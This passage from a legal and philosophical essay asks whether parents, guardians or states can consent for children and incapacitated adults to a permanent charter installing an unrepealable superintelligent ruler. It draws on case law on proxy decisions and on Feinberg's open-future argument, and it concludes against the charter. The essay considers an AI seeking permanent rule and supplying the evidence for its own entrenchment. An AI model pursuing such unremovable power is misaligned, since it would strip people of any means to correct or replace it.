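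Locke and Hobbes both give the rescuer of an abandoned child power over her. Locke thinks the rescuer takes on a duty to raise her to be a free adult, while Hobbes thinks he acquires her and all her descendants as subjects. Locke's account is much closer to how people treat rescuers now. A doctor who saves a baby's life has no claim on her obedience when she is thirty, and a machine that had cured her would have no such claim either.

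### Choices the law keeps personal

In English law, sections 27 to 29 of the Mental Capacity Act do not allow anyone to make certain decisions for an adult without capacity, however well they know the person. These include consenting to marriage or a civil partnership, sexual relations, a divorce based on two years' separation, a child's adoption, or fertility treatment that needs statutory consent. Section 29 also excludes voting on the person's behalf in a referendum or an election for public office.

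The excluded decisions are mostly ones that get much of their meaning from the person who makes them. A mother's consent to a wedding, for example, cannot stand in for the groom's. Permanence does not explain the list, because the same Act lets a proxy consent to an amputation but not to a marriage, which can end in divorce. Nor can a proxy vote, though a voter can choose another party next time.

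Even if no one can consent for another person, a decision can still be made without that person's consent. If a mother lacks capacity to agree to her child's adoption, an English court can dispense with her consent and make the order because the child needs a home. The court takes responsibility for the decision and does not treat her as having agreed. Supporters of the charter could likewise argue that dependents need protection so badly that their consent is unnecessary, but they would then have to defend rule without consent.

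Voting is unusual because British law does not require mental capacity for it. Alzheimer's Society's *Can people with dementia vote?* explains that everyone with dementia keeps the right to vote and that an attorney or deputy cannot decide how they vote. A voter who cannot reach the polling station may appoint a proxy, but in election law a proxy only casts the vote the voter has chosen. In a British referendum on the charter, Harold and Bridget could therefore be on the register and entitled to help at the polling station, but nobody could lawfully choose for them.

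Section 29 says only that this Act does not permit proxy votes. Parliament could allow them in another statute, so the section shows where British law now draws the line, but not whether that line is right.

### A child's nationality

Courts have dealt with parents' political choices for their children most directly in disputes about citizenship. Marie Elizabeth Elg was born in Brooklyn in 1907 to Swedish parents, and her mother took her to Sweden when she was four. Her father later returned to Sweden and gave up his American citizenship. At 21 she obtained an American passport and moved back to the United States, but officials eventually told her she was an alien and threatened to deport her. In *Perkins v. Elg* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court held that her parents' choices had not taken away the citizenship she acquired at birth, provided that she chose to keep it and returned when she reached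 adulthood.

Current American rules protect the child more directly. A parent cannot renounce a child's citizenship. A minor who wants to renounce it must convince a consular officer that she understands the consequences and is acting voluntarily. If she does renounce it, federal law lets her reclaim it within six months after her eighteenth birthday.

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) took the opposite approach. When Germany lost territory to Poland, Article 91 made most Germans living there Polish, but gave those over 18 two years to choose German nationality instead. Parents' choices covered their children under 18. A seventeen-year-old girl's nationality could therefore change because of her father's choice, and the treaty gave her no separate choice when she turned eighteen.

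This is the best precedent for supporters of the charter, since parents made a serious and lasting political choice for their children and an international treaty recognized it. The diplomats adopted the rule because the border had already moved, everyone needed a nationality, and a family whose members belonged to different states might have had to separate. Those reasons don't require anyone to decide this year who will rule Leila for the rest of her life.

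Article 91 also said that a husband's choice covered his wife. Few people would now accept this as evidence that a husband can give political consent for an adult woman, so the rule about children needs a better defence than appearing in the same sentence. Changing nationality may have been hard in the 1920s, but a German or Polish child could still grow up to emigrate, naturalize elsewhere or help change the government. The choice between two states therefore left the child more options than a choice that abolishes all the alternatives would.

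### The case for voting by proxy

A growing number of scholars think the law is wrong to keep proxies out of elections. In 1986, the demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents should vote on their children's behalf, as part of a response to low birth rates. In 2003 and 2008, members of the German parliament from several parties put forward motions for a right to vote from birth, which parents would exercise until the child came of age, but neither motion succeeded.

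*Give Parents the Vote* (Kleinfeld and Sachs, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of letting parents vote on their children's behalf. Children make up about 23 per cent of American citizens, and the country already counts them when it distributes seats in Congress and draws districts. But because children cannot vote, counting them only gives more weight to the votes of adults who live near them. Connecticut's 743,000 children earned it an extra seat in the House of Representatives after the 2020 census, and only adults could vote on who would fill it. Kleinfeld and Sachs conclude that Americans already have a form of proxy voting for children, with strangers as the proxies.

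Under this proposal, two parents with one child would each cast one and a half votes, giving the family three. The parents could vote differently from each other, and either could request a separate ballot to record the child's own preference. The proxy must be an eligible voter in the same political community, with general responsibility for the dependent's care. Court-appointed guardians of adults would qualify, so Bridget's brother could cast two votes. Institutions would not qualify, partly because only natural persons may vote. This would prevent a government from voting on behalf of the orphans in its care and a superintelligence from voting on behalf of anyone.

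Nussbaum (2009), in *The Capabilities of People with Cognitive Disabilities*, argued that guardians should be able to vote on behalf of adults such as Bridget, who cannot form a view for a guardian to pass on. As Kleinfeld and Sachs quote her, a guardian who votes with a disabled person's interests in mind "still has but a single vote", although two people share the interest. Guardians already manage these adults' property and contracts, and Nussbaum saw no reason to treat political interests as less important.

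Kleinfeld and Sachs argue that parents have the authority to decide what their child's interests are, as they do when they choose her religion. On their view, the proxy does not have to guess what the dependent would choose, so a mother votes on her son's behalf even if he would vote differently. A preference predictor would therefore be no use, and they reject appointing someone else to guess how a child might vote in the future.

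### Objections to proxy votes

Many parents would use a child's vote to support the party they already vote for. Kleinfeld and Sachs accept this, but reply that the average adult voter, who would otherwise decide, knows and cares less about the child. They compare the parent to one making a medical decision in an emergency room. She isn't a medical expert and might even consider the cost, but the law lets her decide because nobody else can be expected to do better. Andrew Rehfeld, one of the critics they answer, predicts that politicians would respond with benefits for people aged 30 to 50 that have nothing to do with children. That could happen, though childless voters are presumably just as self-interested.

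The *Notre Dame Law Review* published two critical replies alongside the article. Fishkin (2025), in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, argues that every voter, whether a parent or not, is entitled to an equal vote. He would lower the voting age instead, citing evidence that high-school students are as able to vote as young adults. In July 2025, the British government announced plans to lower the voting age for parliamentary elections to 16. Applied to the charter, Fishkin's reform would help an informed fifteen-year-old but not Leila.

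Stephanopoulos (2025), in *Give Young Adults The Vote*, thinks parents are the wrong proxies because young adults are politically much closer to children than parents are, and both young adults and children are currently quite liberal. According to Rationally BASED's *give parents the vote*, the law professor Sam Moyn proposed on Ross Douthat's podcast giving extra weight to the votes of people aged 18 to 29, and Douthat called the idea "daft".

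The idea seems less daft for the charter than for an ordinary election. A woman of nineteen would live under the ruler for nearly as long as Leila, so she has a similar reason to worry about its later conduct. But Stephanopoulos's argument about shared opinions works badly for a six-year-old, who has few opinions to share, and having similar politics doesn't give one person authority over another. In their reply, *What is Voting For?* (2025), Kleinfeld and Sachs trace the disagreement to whether parents are the right people to represent children politically. All four scholars agree that the present system harms children.

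The most serious objection to proxy voting for disabled adults is about dignity. Some disability-rights lawyers argue that a proxy vote replaces the person's own choice with somebody else's. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that it would affect only people who already cannot vote, so the insult, if there is one, comes from the earlier exclusion. That answer works in American states that remove voters under guardianship from the rolls, but less well in Britain, where Bridget has kept her right to vote and a guardian's ballot would have to replace her own.

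Jason Karlawish and colleagues raised a different objection in 2004, comparing voting to jury service and the military draft, which citizens cannot hand to someone else. Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that elections exist partly to reflect each citizen's interests in proportion, while juries and armies do not. This is a good reply for elections, but their case depends heavily on what a vote is for, and what the charter requires is different.

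### From a proxy vote to proxy consent

Proxy voting in ordinary elections seems defensible, though not obviously better than a lower voting age. A supporter of the charter might argue that if Leila's father may vote for her on taxes, schools and war, he may vote for her on the charter too. This argument gets some support from Kleinfeld and Sachs, who write that children are among "the governed" whose consent a just government needs, and that if children cannot consent directly, "we should think about what might be done instead".

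But the argument they go on to make is about protecting interests. They assume that one purpose of voting is to defend the interests of a community's members in proportion to their numbers, and they show that parents would do this for children better than strangers do. With a proxy vote of this kind, politicians who ignore Leila risk losing a vote. The vote doesn't show that she has authorized the winner, and in an ordinary election it doesn't need to, because the winner must face the voters again.

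Suppose her country votes every four years and the next election comes when she is eight. Her parents would cast her ballot when she is eight, twelve and sixteen. She would first vote at twenty, and by eighty-four she would have voted seventeen times. Her parents' mistakes would affect her, perhaps badly, but she could help correct them. Under the charter, the only vote ever held takes place when she is six.

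Kleinfeld and Sachs rely on this later correction when they discuss teenagers who disagree with their parents. They see no deep injustice to the teenagers because "They're only being asked to wait until the law says they're adults". The best defence of proxy voting for children thus depends on the teenagers eventually getting what they are waiting for, which the charter would prevent.

Proxy ballots could even impose the charter on adults who had rejected it. Imagine 100 people, of whom 28 are children, the same share as in the world. Half of the 72 adults are parents. Of the 36 parents, 24 vote yes because they hope for cures for their children, but only 11 of the other 36 adults do. The charter loses by 37 votes to 35. If the parents also cast their children's ballots in roughly the same proportion, 19 to 9, it wins by 54 to 46. This might be a fair result in an ordinary election, since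 the children's interests would have counted, but here the deciding votes would be cast for children who had never seen the question, and would help to take away those children's own later votes.

Bridget will never vote herself, but the objection still applies to her through her brother. In ordinary elections, he or a later guardian could change her vote as they learned how each government treated people like her. The charter would fix his first guess for the rest of her life. Harold may not live to see another election, but he left a written refusal, so it is odd to describe anyone else's agreement as his consent.

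### Can a state commit its dependents?

Suppose instead that nobody votes on behalf of dependents, and the charter takes effect because governments sign it as a treaty or adults approve it in a referendum. States routinely commit children in this way. Leila will inherit her country's debts, borders and alliances, and no official has asked her father to accept them for her. The question here is whether a state's power to commit people extends to a permanent change of ruler. Whether states may rule children without consent, as they already do, is a separate question.

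A treaty has the weaker claim. Locke held in a later chapter of the *Second Treatise* that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws, because the people only delegated that power to it. Modern treaties give real powers to international bodies, so few governments follow Locke strictly. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), all the parties to a treaty can agree to end it at any time, even if it has no withdrawal clause. People who were children when their government signed can later elect one that tries to negotiate a way out, but under the charter no government would have the power to do this.

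A referendum avoids the complaint about delegation, since the voters decide for themselves. In 1948 about 52 per cent of voters in Newfoundland chose to join Canada, and the next year every infant there became part of Canada too. That was very hard to reverse, yet it does not seem to have wronged the infants. But their parents' generation had settled only which country they would grow up in. As adults, they still had a say in running it through Canadian elections, and they could leave or campaign for independence.

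Under Locke's account of majority rule, even a large majority could not bind Leila permanently. He argued that a majority can bind the members of a political community because each of them agreed to join and to accept its decisions. A child has made no such agreement. Modern constitutions don't require one and make most children citizens at birth, so a supporter of the charter could say that Leila is already a member and must accept the result. But if so, she should have a member's share in later decisions when she grows up, and the charter would deny her that.

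Some democracies have a few rules that later voters cannot amend. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the principle of democracy. The adults who adopted it bound generations of Germans who were infants or unborn at the time, without giving them a right to amend those rules. But the rules protect those children's power to choose their governments as adults, and another article allows for the German people to freely adopt a different constitution one day. The charter would instead entrench one ruler and end the power to choose another.

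*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* reads Locke as giving each generation control of its own political future, an idea that interested the American revolutionaries. Thomas Jefferson took it furthest, arguing in a 1789 letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after about nineteen years, because he calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. Madison replied that some debts, such as those incurred to win independence, benefit later generations, and that regular expiry would make government and property insecure.

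Madison was probably right about ordinary laws. Having to re-enact property law every nineteen years would cause frequent confusion, and children benefit from bridges and peace treaties they never approved. To explain why old laws also bind new adults, he said that people assent tacitly when they don't object. That is plausible if their objections could lead to repeal. Under the charter, Leila's silence at thirty might mean that she approved of the ruler, or only that she had learned objecting made no difference.

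## How does the law treat proxy choices that cannot be undone?

A sixteen-year-old who buys a motorbike on credit can usually cancel, or "disaffirm", the contract, either at once or within a reasonable time after she turns eighteen. The seller has no such right. She may have to return the motorbike, and she must still pay a fair price for necessities such as food and clothing, but otherwise she can cancel contracts she made before she knew much about business.

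Leila's father would accept the charter on her behalf. New York's common law used to let children disaffirm agreements their parents accepted for them, as well as their own. But a legislature can make exceptions, and a court relied on one in a famous case about a mother's consent.

### A mother's signature

In 1975 Teri Shields signed two forms that let a photographer use nude pictures of her daughter Brooke, a ten-year-old model, "for any purpose whatsoever". The fee was $450. In 1980 Brooke Shields learned that a French magazine had printed some of them. She tried to buy the negatives, then sued to stop any further use of the pictures, complaining that "they are not me now". Her case was weaker because she had once used the pictures herself in a book about her life, as the University of Oregon's *Shields v. Gross* records.

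In *Shields v. Gross*, an intermediate court let Shields cancel her mother's consent to the use of her picture, under the general rule about minors' contracts. New York's highest court reversed in 1983 by four votes to three. Judge Simons, writing for the majority, accepted that the common law would have let her cancel a consent given on her behalf. But the common law had never given her a right to stop people from using her picture. The legislature created that right in 1909, and provided in the same statute that a parent's written consent would bar a minor's claim. Simons also thought that an industry that depends on child models needed certainty, and he added that a worried parent could sign a narrower form.

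Judge Jasen, dissenting, put the protection of children above trade. Shields, by then 17, wanted only to control how the photographer used the pictures from then on, not to take back anything he had already earned. Simons may have read the statute correctly, but Jasen's point makes the result look harsh, since the photographer would have lost little that he had a strong claim to keep.

This precedent is useful to the charter's supporters because a parent's signature bound a girl for life, and a legislature had taken away her power to cancel that consent. But Simons relied on the legislature having created the right it allowed parents to waive. The charter's drafters did not create Leila's claim to a say in who governs her. Teri Shields could also have limited her consent to one book or one year, whereas Leila's father could only accept or reject the whole charter. And New York's voters can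 still elect a legislature that changes the statute.

### Waiving a child's right to sue

American courts disagree more openly about the forms parents sign at skate parks and play centres to waive a child's right to sue if the business carelessly injures her.

Andrew Hojnowski was twelve when he broke his thigh bone at a New Jersey skate park in 2003. His mother had signed a release the month before. In *Andrew Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park* (2006), Justice Zazzali held for the state's supreme court that the release could not stop Andrew from suing. New Jersey parents need a judge's approval to settle a child's claim after an injury, and he thought children deserved as much protection before one, when a parent may not even have read the form. A waiver could leave an injured child with no money for his care. It would also weaken the incentive to be careful for the park, which, unlike a child,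 can inspect the ramps and buy insurance.

The park argued that a waiver was no different from a parent's decision not to sue. Zazzali replied that a child whose parents fail to sue can usually still do so for two years after coming of age, whereas a waiver would destroy the claim, "a far more draconian effect". Zazzali did uphold another part of the form, which sent any dispute to an outside arbitrator. On this view, a parent may choose who hears a child's claim as long as the child can still bring it.

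Pennsylvania's supreme court is stricter. In *Jennifer Santiago and Samuel Santiago v. Philly Trampoline Park, LLC* (2025), a mother had signed a form before an adult's jump threw her three-year-old daughter off a trampoline and fractured the girl's knee. Justice Donohue held that the mother could not commit her daughter even to arbitration. Parents have the care of a child's person, but they have no power over her property unless a court grants it, and an injury claim is property. In court, a judge would supervise the girl's guardian and have to approve any settlement. Arbitration has neither safeguard. A justice who dissented in part (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 2025) objected that arbitration changes how someone pursues a right but not the right itself.

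By contrast, Maryland's highest court enforced a parent's waiver by five votes to two in *BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc. v. Russell Rosen* (2013). Ephraim Rosen, aged five, had fallen head first from a plastic hippopotamus in a shop's play area onto thinly carpeted concrete, and needed emergency surgery on his skull. His father had signed the shop's waiver fifteen months earlier. Judge Battaglia started from the presumption that parents act in their children's best interests. She listed decisions that Maryland already left to them, including psychiatric treatment, home schooling and, at that time, marriage at fifteen. Maryland parents can also settle a child's existing claim without a judge's approval. In an earlier case, a mother settled for $7,500 after a car crash, then discovered that her daughter had a seizure disorder from a brain injury. The court held the family to the settlement.

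Colorado's legislature agrees with Maryland. It overrode a ruling by the state's supreme court and declared that a parent's informed waiver deserves the same dignity as a choice about schooling or medical treatment. Kentucky's supreme court sided with New Jersey in a case about a for-profit trampoline park, according to Justia's *Miller v. House of Boom Kentucky, LLC*. *Sign Here*, a law-review note that criticizes these waivers, reports that Minnesota's supreme court has not yet settled the public policy question.

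New Jersey has the better argument. Parents have the power to decide for their children so that they can try to benefit them, as they do when they choose an operation or a school. A waiver mainly benefits the business. The child gets to skate in return, but Zazzali doubted that skate parks would close if they had to pay for injuries caused by their carelessness.

The charter would fail even under Maryland's rules. Maryland courts will not enforce a release that covers intentional harm or gross negligence. Nor will they enforce one if one side's bargaining power is so great that the other is at the mercy of its carelessness, or if the business provides an essential public service, such as a utility. The charter would leave people without a remedy even for deliberate mistreatment, and a permanent ruler would have more bargaining power than any shop and would control essential services. The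 drafters could not defend the charter as a choice of forum, because the ruler would hear complaints against itself, whereas the skate park's arbitrator was an outsider.

### Carrie Buck

Judges have had to think harder about permanence in cases about sterilising a person with an intellectual disability than in disputes over waivers, which are about money. Surgeons can rarely reverse sterilisation, and the person may not understand what they would lose.

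In 1924, Virginia passed a law that let the heads of state institutions have inmates sterilised for their own good and society's. The first person chosen was Carrie Buck, a teenager whose foster parents had sent her to an institution after she became pregnant, she said, because their nephew had raped her. Officials classed Buck, her mother and her baby as "feeble-minded", and in Buck v. Bell (1927) the U.S. Supreme Court approved the operation by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Surgeons sterilised Buck that October. More than 60,000 Americans were sterilised under similar laws.

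Virginia sterilised dependents under a power meant to protect them. Buck had a guardian, a lawyer, a hearing before the institution's board and appeals through the state courts, and Holmes praised the law's care for her rights. But the legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that her lawyer was a former member of that board who supported sterilisation and called no witnesses for her. Buck's daughter, the third "generation", made the school honour roll before dying at eight.

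Bridget could have been on such a list if she had lived in Virginia at the time. Buck had a hearing, but it gave her no protection because everyone with a part in it wanted the same result. Bridget's brother should therefore want to know who would choose and pay any advocate that the charter's drafters offered Bridget.

### Canada, England and Australia

Later cases involved families with much kinder motives. Eve was a young woman in Prince Edward Island with an intellectual disability, and her mother worried that Eve might become pregnant without understanding how. According to Global Health Rights, her elderly mother would then have had to raise the child. The first judge refused to authorise sterilisation, but an appeal court allowed it and later ordered a hysterectomy.

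In *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously overturned that order. Justice Gérard La Forest held that a court may use its protective power, parens patriae, only for the dependent person's benefit. Surgeons could treat a disease even if the treatment left Eve infertile, but a court could "never" safely determine that sterilizing her without her consent for any other purpose was for her benefit (quoted in UBC's *The Eve Decision, 1986*). The Manitoba Law Reform Commission took the ruling to mean that "no one" could now lawfully consent to such an operation on the person's behalf.

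Six months later the House of Lords rejected that approach in Re B (1987). Jeanette was 17 and in the care of an English council. She had the understanding of a child of five or six and could not connect sex with pregnancy. Doctors expected labour to terrify her and thought the contraceptive pill would probably not work for her. The Lords unanimously allowed her sterilisation. Lord Hailsham could not reconcile the Canadian rule with concern for the person's welfare, since it would forbid the operation even if it was plainly the kindest choice. Lord Templeman added that nobody should sterilise a girl under 18 without permission from a High Court judge.

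The Lords had to decide quickly because Jeanette would turn 18 within weeks, and it was unclear whether any English court could authorise the operation after that. The deadline came from a gap in the law, not from her health. Voters on the charter might face a similar deadline if the campaign told parents that the offer would expire on polling day. A proxy should ask what would happen to the child if the deadline passed, and whether whoever set it could change it.

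Australia's High Court took a middle course in *Secretary, Department of Health and Community Services v. J.W.B. and S.M.B* (Mason, Dawson and colleagues, 1992). The case concerned a 14-year-old girl known as Marion, who had an intellectual disability, severe deafness and epilepsy. Her parents wanted surgeons to remove her womb and ovaries, which would prevent pregnancy and menstruation and, they hoped, calm some of her distress. They argued that this was much like other major decisions parents make. AIFS, an Australian family research institute, counts two earlier rulings that required a court's approval and two that left the matter to parents.

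The High Court's majority held that parents needed a court's approval for an operation that would make their child infertile, unless the infertility was a by-product of treating a disease.

The first was a significant risk of a wrong decision. People might misjudge whether a child could consent now or would be able to later. Doctors have great influence over such decisions, but they may see only the medical side, and a few act improperly. Even devoted parents have interests of their own, because they do the exhausting work of care and would have to help with a grandchild.

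The second was that a wrong decision would have especially grave consequences. The girl would lose the ability to have children, and she might also have to live with knowing that others had done this to her against her wishes or interests.

Both reasons are needed, because a judge is worth the delay and expense only when a mistake is both fairly likely and very bad. Parents often choose the wrong school, but they can move the child. They seldom choose wrongly about operations on which a child's life depends, because the doctors' advice is clear. The court also treated sterilisation as a last resort, to be considered after milder measures had failed.

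Justice Brennan dissented and would have denied the power to judges as well. He thought "best interests" gave judges no ranking of values to apply, so the result would depend on each judge's own values. His objection has some force. The case went back to the Family Court, which authorised Marion's operation.

The three countries disagree about whether a judge may approve such a choice, but none leaves the decision to parents alone. The majority's reasons in Marion's case apply easily to the charter. The risk of error is high because nobody has lived under a superintelligent ruler, and the consequences would last as long as the ruler did. The Canadian rule would be even stricter, because it forbids a permanent step for anyone who cannot consent to it and might not benefit from it. That is probably too strict for medicine. Jeanette's doctors knew roughly what pregnancy would do to her, and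 could compare it with an operation surgeons had performed many times. La Forest's doubt about whether anyone can safely judge the benefit is far more convincing when applied to a form of government that has never existed.

### When other people benefit

One reason to distrust the operation on Eve was that her mother would have benefited from it. The purpose of medical research and organ donation is to help other people, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much a proxy may ask of a dependent for others' benefit.

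The American rules on research with children protect a child's refusal and also sort studies by risk. A parent may enrol a child in a study with minimal risk, meaning roughly what she would meet in daily life or at a routine check-up, so a needle prick that only helps others is allowed. If the risk is higher, the study must normally offer her a benefit that justifies it. A study that offers her no benefit may go only slightly above minimal risk. In that case it must be likely to produce important knowledge about a condition she has, and both parents must usually agree. Anything beyond that needs approval from the federal health secretary after expert advice and public comment. A parent may withdraw the child from a study at any time.

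Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute (2001) shows why the limits are tight. Researchers in Baltimore compared cheap ways of partly removing lead paint from old houses and measured lead in the blood of young children living there. The researchers could argue that many of the children's families would otherwise have rented somewhere worse. Maryland's highest court held that a parent cannot consent to a child's participation in research that offers the child no treatment and poses any health risk. It later clarified that "any risk" meant more than minimal risk.

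The same court decided the case about the plastic hippopotamus, and Battaglia wrote in that decision that Grimes had mainly concerned the researchers' procedures and placed no limit on a parent's right to make contracts for a child. That reading is hard to reconcile with the plain words of Grimes.

In Strunk v. Strunk (1969), a Kentucky court allowed Jerry Strunk, a 27-year-old with the understanding of a six-year-old, to be a kidney donor for his dying brother Tommy. Four of the seven judges approved the transplant because Jerry depended on Tommy, and a psychiatrist had warned that losing him would hurt Jerry badly. The other three thought the benefit to Jerry was too speculative to justify taking an organ from someone who could not consent.

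Curran v. Bosze (1990) concerned twins aged three and a half. Their father wanted doctors to test them as bone marrow donors for their twelve-year-old half-brother, who had leukaemia. Their mother refused. The Illinois Supreme Court would not overrule her, and the boy died later that year. The court saw no way to know what three-year-olds would choose if they were competent. It also applied a best-interests test, looking for an existing close relationship between donor and patient and a caregiver who would support the donor through the procedure. The twins had met their half-brother only twice.

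One court allowed the donation of a kidney, which never grows back, while another refused a donation of bone marrow, which grows back within weeks. Both courts based their decisions mainly on how the donor would benefit, so reversibility was not decisive even in cases where someone else's life was at stake.

The charter's supporters would probably cite its benefits to billions of people. The donation cases do not forbid a proxy from considering those benefits, but they require a benefit to the dependent herself. Leila might well benefit, since she would be safer in a world without epidemics. Bridget's brother would have to consider whether the ruler's general benefits would reach someone who cannot ask for them.

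Some parents would see the charter as a cause and want their children to share in it. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar wish in Prince v. Massachusetts (1944). Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, took her nine-year-old niece Betty, who was in her care, to offer religious magazines on the street. This broke a child labour law, and the Court upheld Prince's conviction even though Betty believed the work was her duty to God. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote that parents may be free to become martyrs themselves, but may not "make martyrs of their children" before the children are old enough to choose.

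That language overstates the danger to Betty, who risked little more than a cold evening and some rude remarks. But the principle is sound, and it covers political causes as well as religious ones. A father's certainty that superintelligent rule will save humanity does not entitle him to give up his daughter's right to repeal it, though he can give up his own.

### How the charter would fare

No court applies one checklist to all these decisions, but judges repeatedly ask whether this dependent needs the step, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether a less drastic step would be enough, whether the dependent will gain capacity if the decision is delayed, and whether an independent person has checked the decision. Three of the answers differ among Leila, Harold and Bridget.

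| | Leila, 6 | Harold, 81 | Bridget, 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Need** | None yet shown that only this charter would meet. | Treatment for dementia, if he could get it in no other way. | Safety and good care, which she has now. |
| **Cost of a mistake** | About eighty years under a bad ruler. | A few bad years, against his own written wishes. | Perhaps fifty years, with no way to complain. |
| **Time until capacity** | Twelve years. | None expected without a cure. | None expected. |

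Harold's welfare and his written statement still conflict, but Marion's case supports following the statement. The judges in that case worried about guessing wrongly for a girl who had never been able to decide for herself. That worry applies less to Harold because his statement records his own decision.

Waiting could help Bridget's brother decide for her, though it would not enable her to decide for herself. After a ten-year trial arrangement, he could see how the ruler had treated people who cannot speak, whereas now he would have to take its designers' word. After twelve years, Leila would have the same evidence and could also vote.

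The other three questions have the same answers for everyone, and the charter does badly on all of them because nobody could undo it, a charter with a right of repeal would be a milder option, and no human reviewer would be neutral. A special court could sit before the vote and hear advocates for each group of dependents. That would be much better than nothing, but the court would have no evidence about similar rulers to compare with the medical evidence about similar patients that judges can use in sterilisation cases.

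Judges weigh these questions against one another, and a great enough need can justify a choice that cannot be undone. A charter could therefore do poorly on several of the questions and still be right.

### When delay would do serious harm

Suppose a two-year-old has a cancer in one eye that will spread to her brain, and drugs and lasers have failed to stop it. A surgeon can save her by removing the eye. The loss is permanent, and she won't be able to consent to anything so serious for more than a decade. Her parents can still agree to the operation, and a court would probably overrule them if they refused.

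Doctors sometimes need no proxy. Mason and colleagues describe a law in Australia's Northern Territory that lets a doctor operate without consent to prevent death or serious permanent disability when waiting for consent is impracticable. The law therefore has no general rule against irreversible decisions for dependents. A child may have a moral claim to having her choices kept open, but keeping them open requires action when waiting would itself do permanent harm.

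Supporters of the charter could say that humanity is in the girl's position. If a war or an engineered plague were likely to kill Leila before she turned eighteen, her future vote would be worth very little, and her father would be right to trade it for her life.

The comparison is fair, but it depends on facts that the charter's supporters would have to prove. The girl's doctors can see her tumour on a scan, and they know what happened to earlier patients who went without surgery. Forecasts about the fate of the world are much less reliable. The surgeon's power also ends with the operation, and she gains no right to operate again whenever she thinks it wise. Finally, removing an eye is unavoidably permanent, whereas a superintelligence could stop a plague under a charter that voters were free to repeal.

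The analogy would be closest if the power of repeal were itself the danger, for example because a reckless majority might one day dismiss the ruler and build a rival system that killed everyone. Permanence would then be part of the treatment. Even so, a permanent ban on building such systems might be enough, and it would leave people free to change everything else about their government. A proxy who accepted permanent rule for this reason would need evidence that the narrower ban could not work. Much of that evidence would probably have to come from the superintelligence that was seeking to rule.

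## Does a child's claim to an open future rule out permanent commitments?

Courts let a proxy do something permanent to a dependent when the need is great enough, so Leila's father could argue indefinitely about how much the charter is needed. A firmer rule would settle the matter sooner. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed the best-known candidate in 1980. He argued that children have a right to an "open future", which means that other people must keep a child's important options open until she is old enough to choose among them.

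### Rights held in trust

Feinberg sorted rights by who can hold them. Adults and children share some, such as the right not to be beaten. Only adults hold others, and Feldman (2021), in a law-review article on vaccination, lists voting and the free exercise of religion among them. A third group belongs mostly to children. It includes dependency rights, to things like food, shelter and protection, and what Feinberg called rights-in-trust. His argument for these runs roughly as follows:

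1. Adults have a right to make certain choices for themselves, such as what religion to practise.
2. A small child cannot make these choices yet, but will be able to later.
3. Someone can violate her right before she is able to use it, by making sure that the option has gone when she grows up.
4. She therefore has a claim now that other people keep the option open.

In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum quotes Feinberg's illustration of the third step. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down a pavement, but anyone who cut off its legs would already have violated its right to do so.

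The charter seems to fit this pattern. Leila is six and cannot vote yet, and the charter would take away the vote she would otherwise have at eighteen. Feinberg also thought the state, as parens patriae, should defend such claims against a child's own parents. He cited Prince v. Massachusetts, the case of the girl with the religious magazines, in which the Supreme Court recognized an interest in children's growth "into full maturity as citizens".

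### The Amish case

Parents have liberties too. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court weighed them against the state's interest in children. Three Amish fathers in Green County, Wisconsin, refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were fifteen and Vernon Yutzy was fourteen, but the law required attendance until sixteen. The fathers believed that high school would endanger their children's salvation and their own. A county court fined each father $5.

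Chief Justice Burger ruled for the fathers. An expert on Amish society had testified that compulsory high school could destroy the community, while the state was asking for only one or two more years of school. The Amish had also shown that their children grew up healthy, self-supporting and law-abiding without those years. Justice White agreed with the result but stressed that the state may prepare children for a life they might later choose instead of their parents'. Justice Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. The third, Frieda, had testified that she shared her father's view, so Douglas accepted the ruling in her case. He feared that a child whose parents ended her schooling early would be "forever barred" from the modern world's diversity. Three of his colleagues explicitly disagreed with him, according to Foster's *Wisconsin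 v. Yoder (1972)* (2009).

Feinberg's view was close to White's. He wanted courts to protect children's chance to reach adulthood with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible", even when that meant limiting religious liberty.

Leila's father would be making a choice for her that the Amish fathers in Yoder left to their children. A supporter of the charter might welcome Burger's ruling because it let those fathers narrow their children's prospects considerably for the sake of a cause. But although the fathers had made it harder for their children to choose another life, the Amish do not baptize infants. Their young people decide in late adolescence whether to accept baptism, and with it the church's rules.

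### The adult who does not exist yet

Feinberg recognized that his own appeal to the adult a child will become is circular. Suppose Leila's parents can afford either piano lessons or ice hockey, and decide to pay for whichever the adult Leila will be glad of. After ten years of either one, she will probably be glad they chose it. Her parents would be basing their choice on tastes that the choice itself will create.

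He replied that the circularity is less serious than it looks, because a child has a temperament from the start and plays a larger part in shaping herself every year, so parents can follow her lead. Feldman grants this but points out that it doesn't tell parents which talents to pay for. A boy who discovers hockey too late will never play professionally, however well his parents listened to him.

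The circle is less of a problem for the case against the charter. Parents have to choose between piano and hockey, but a right of repeal would be useful to almost any adult Leila might become. If she grows up devoted to the ruler, she doesn't have to use it. She would have reason to regret having the right only if she feared how other voters might use theirs.

### Choosing a child's genes

The bioethicist Dena Davis extended the argument from upbringing to conception. Genetic counsellors try not to steer their clients, but Davis (1997), in *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, observed that most are deeply troubled when, for example, deaf parents ask for help in having a deaf child. If a counsellor weighs the parents' freedom against the child's welfare, she soon has to judge whether a deaf life is a worse one, which many deaf people deny. Instead, Davis proposed weighing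 the parents' autonomy against the child's future autonomy. In a longer law-journal article of the same name, she also applies this test to parents who want to choose their child's sex. Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, asks whether the principle covers the circumcision of boys without a medical reason, which they cannot reverse as men.

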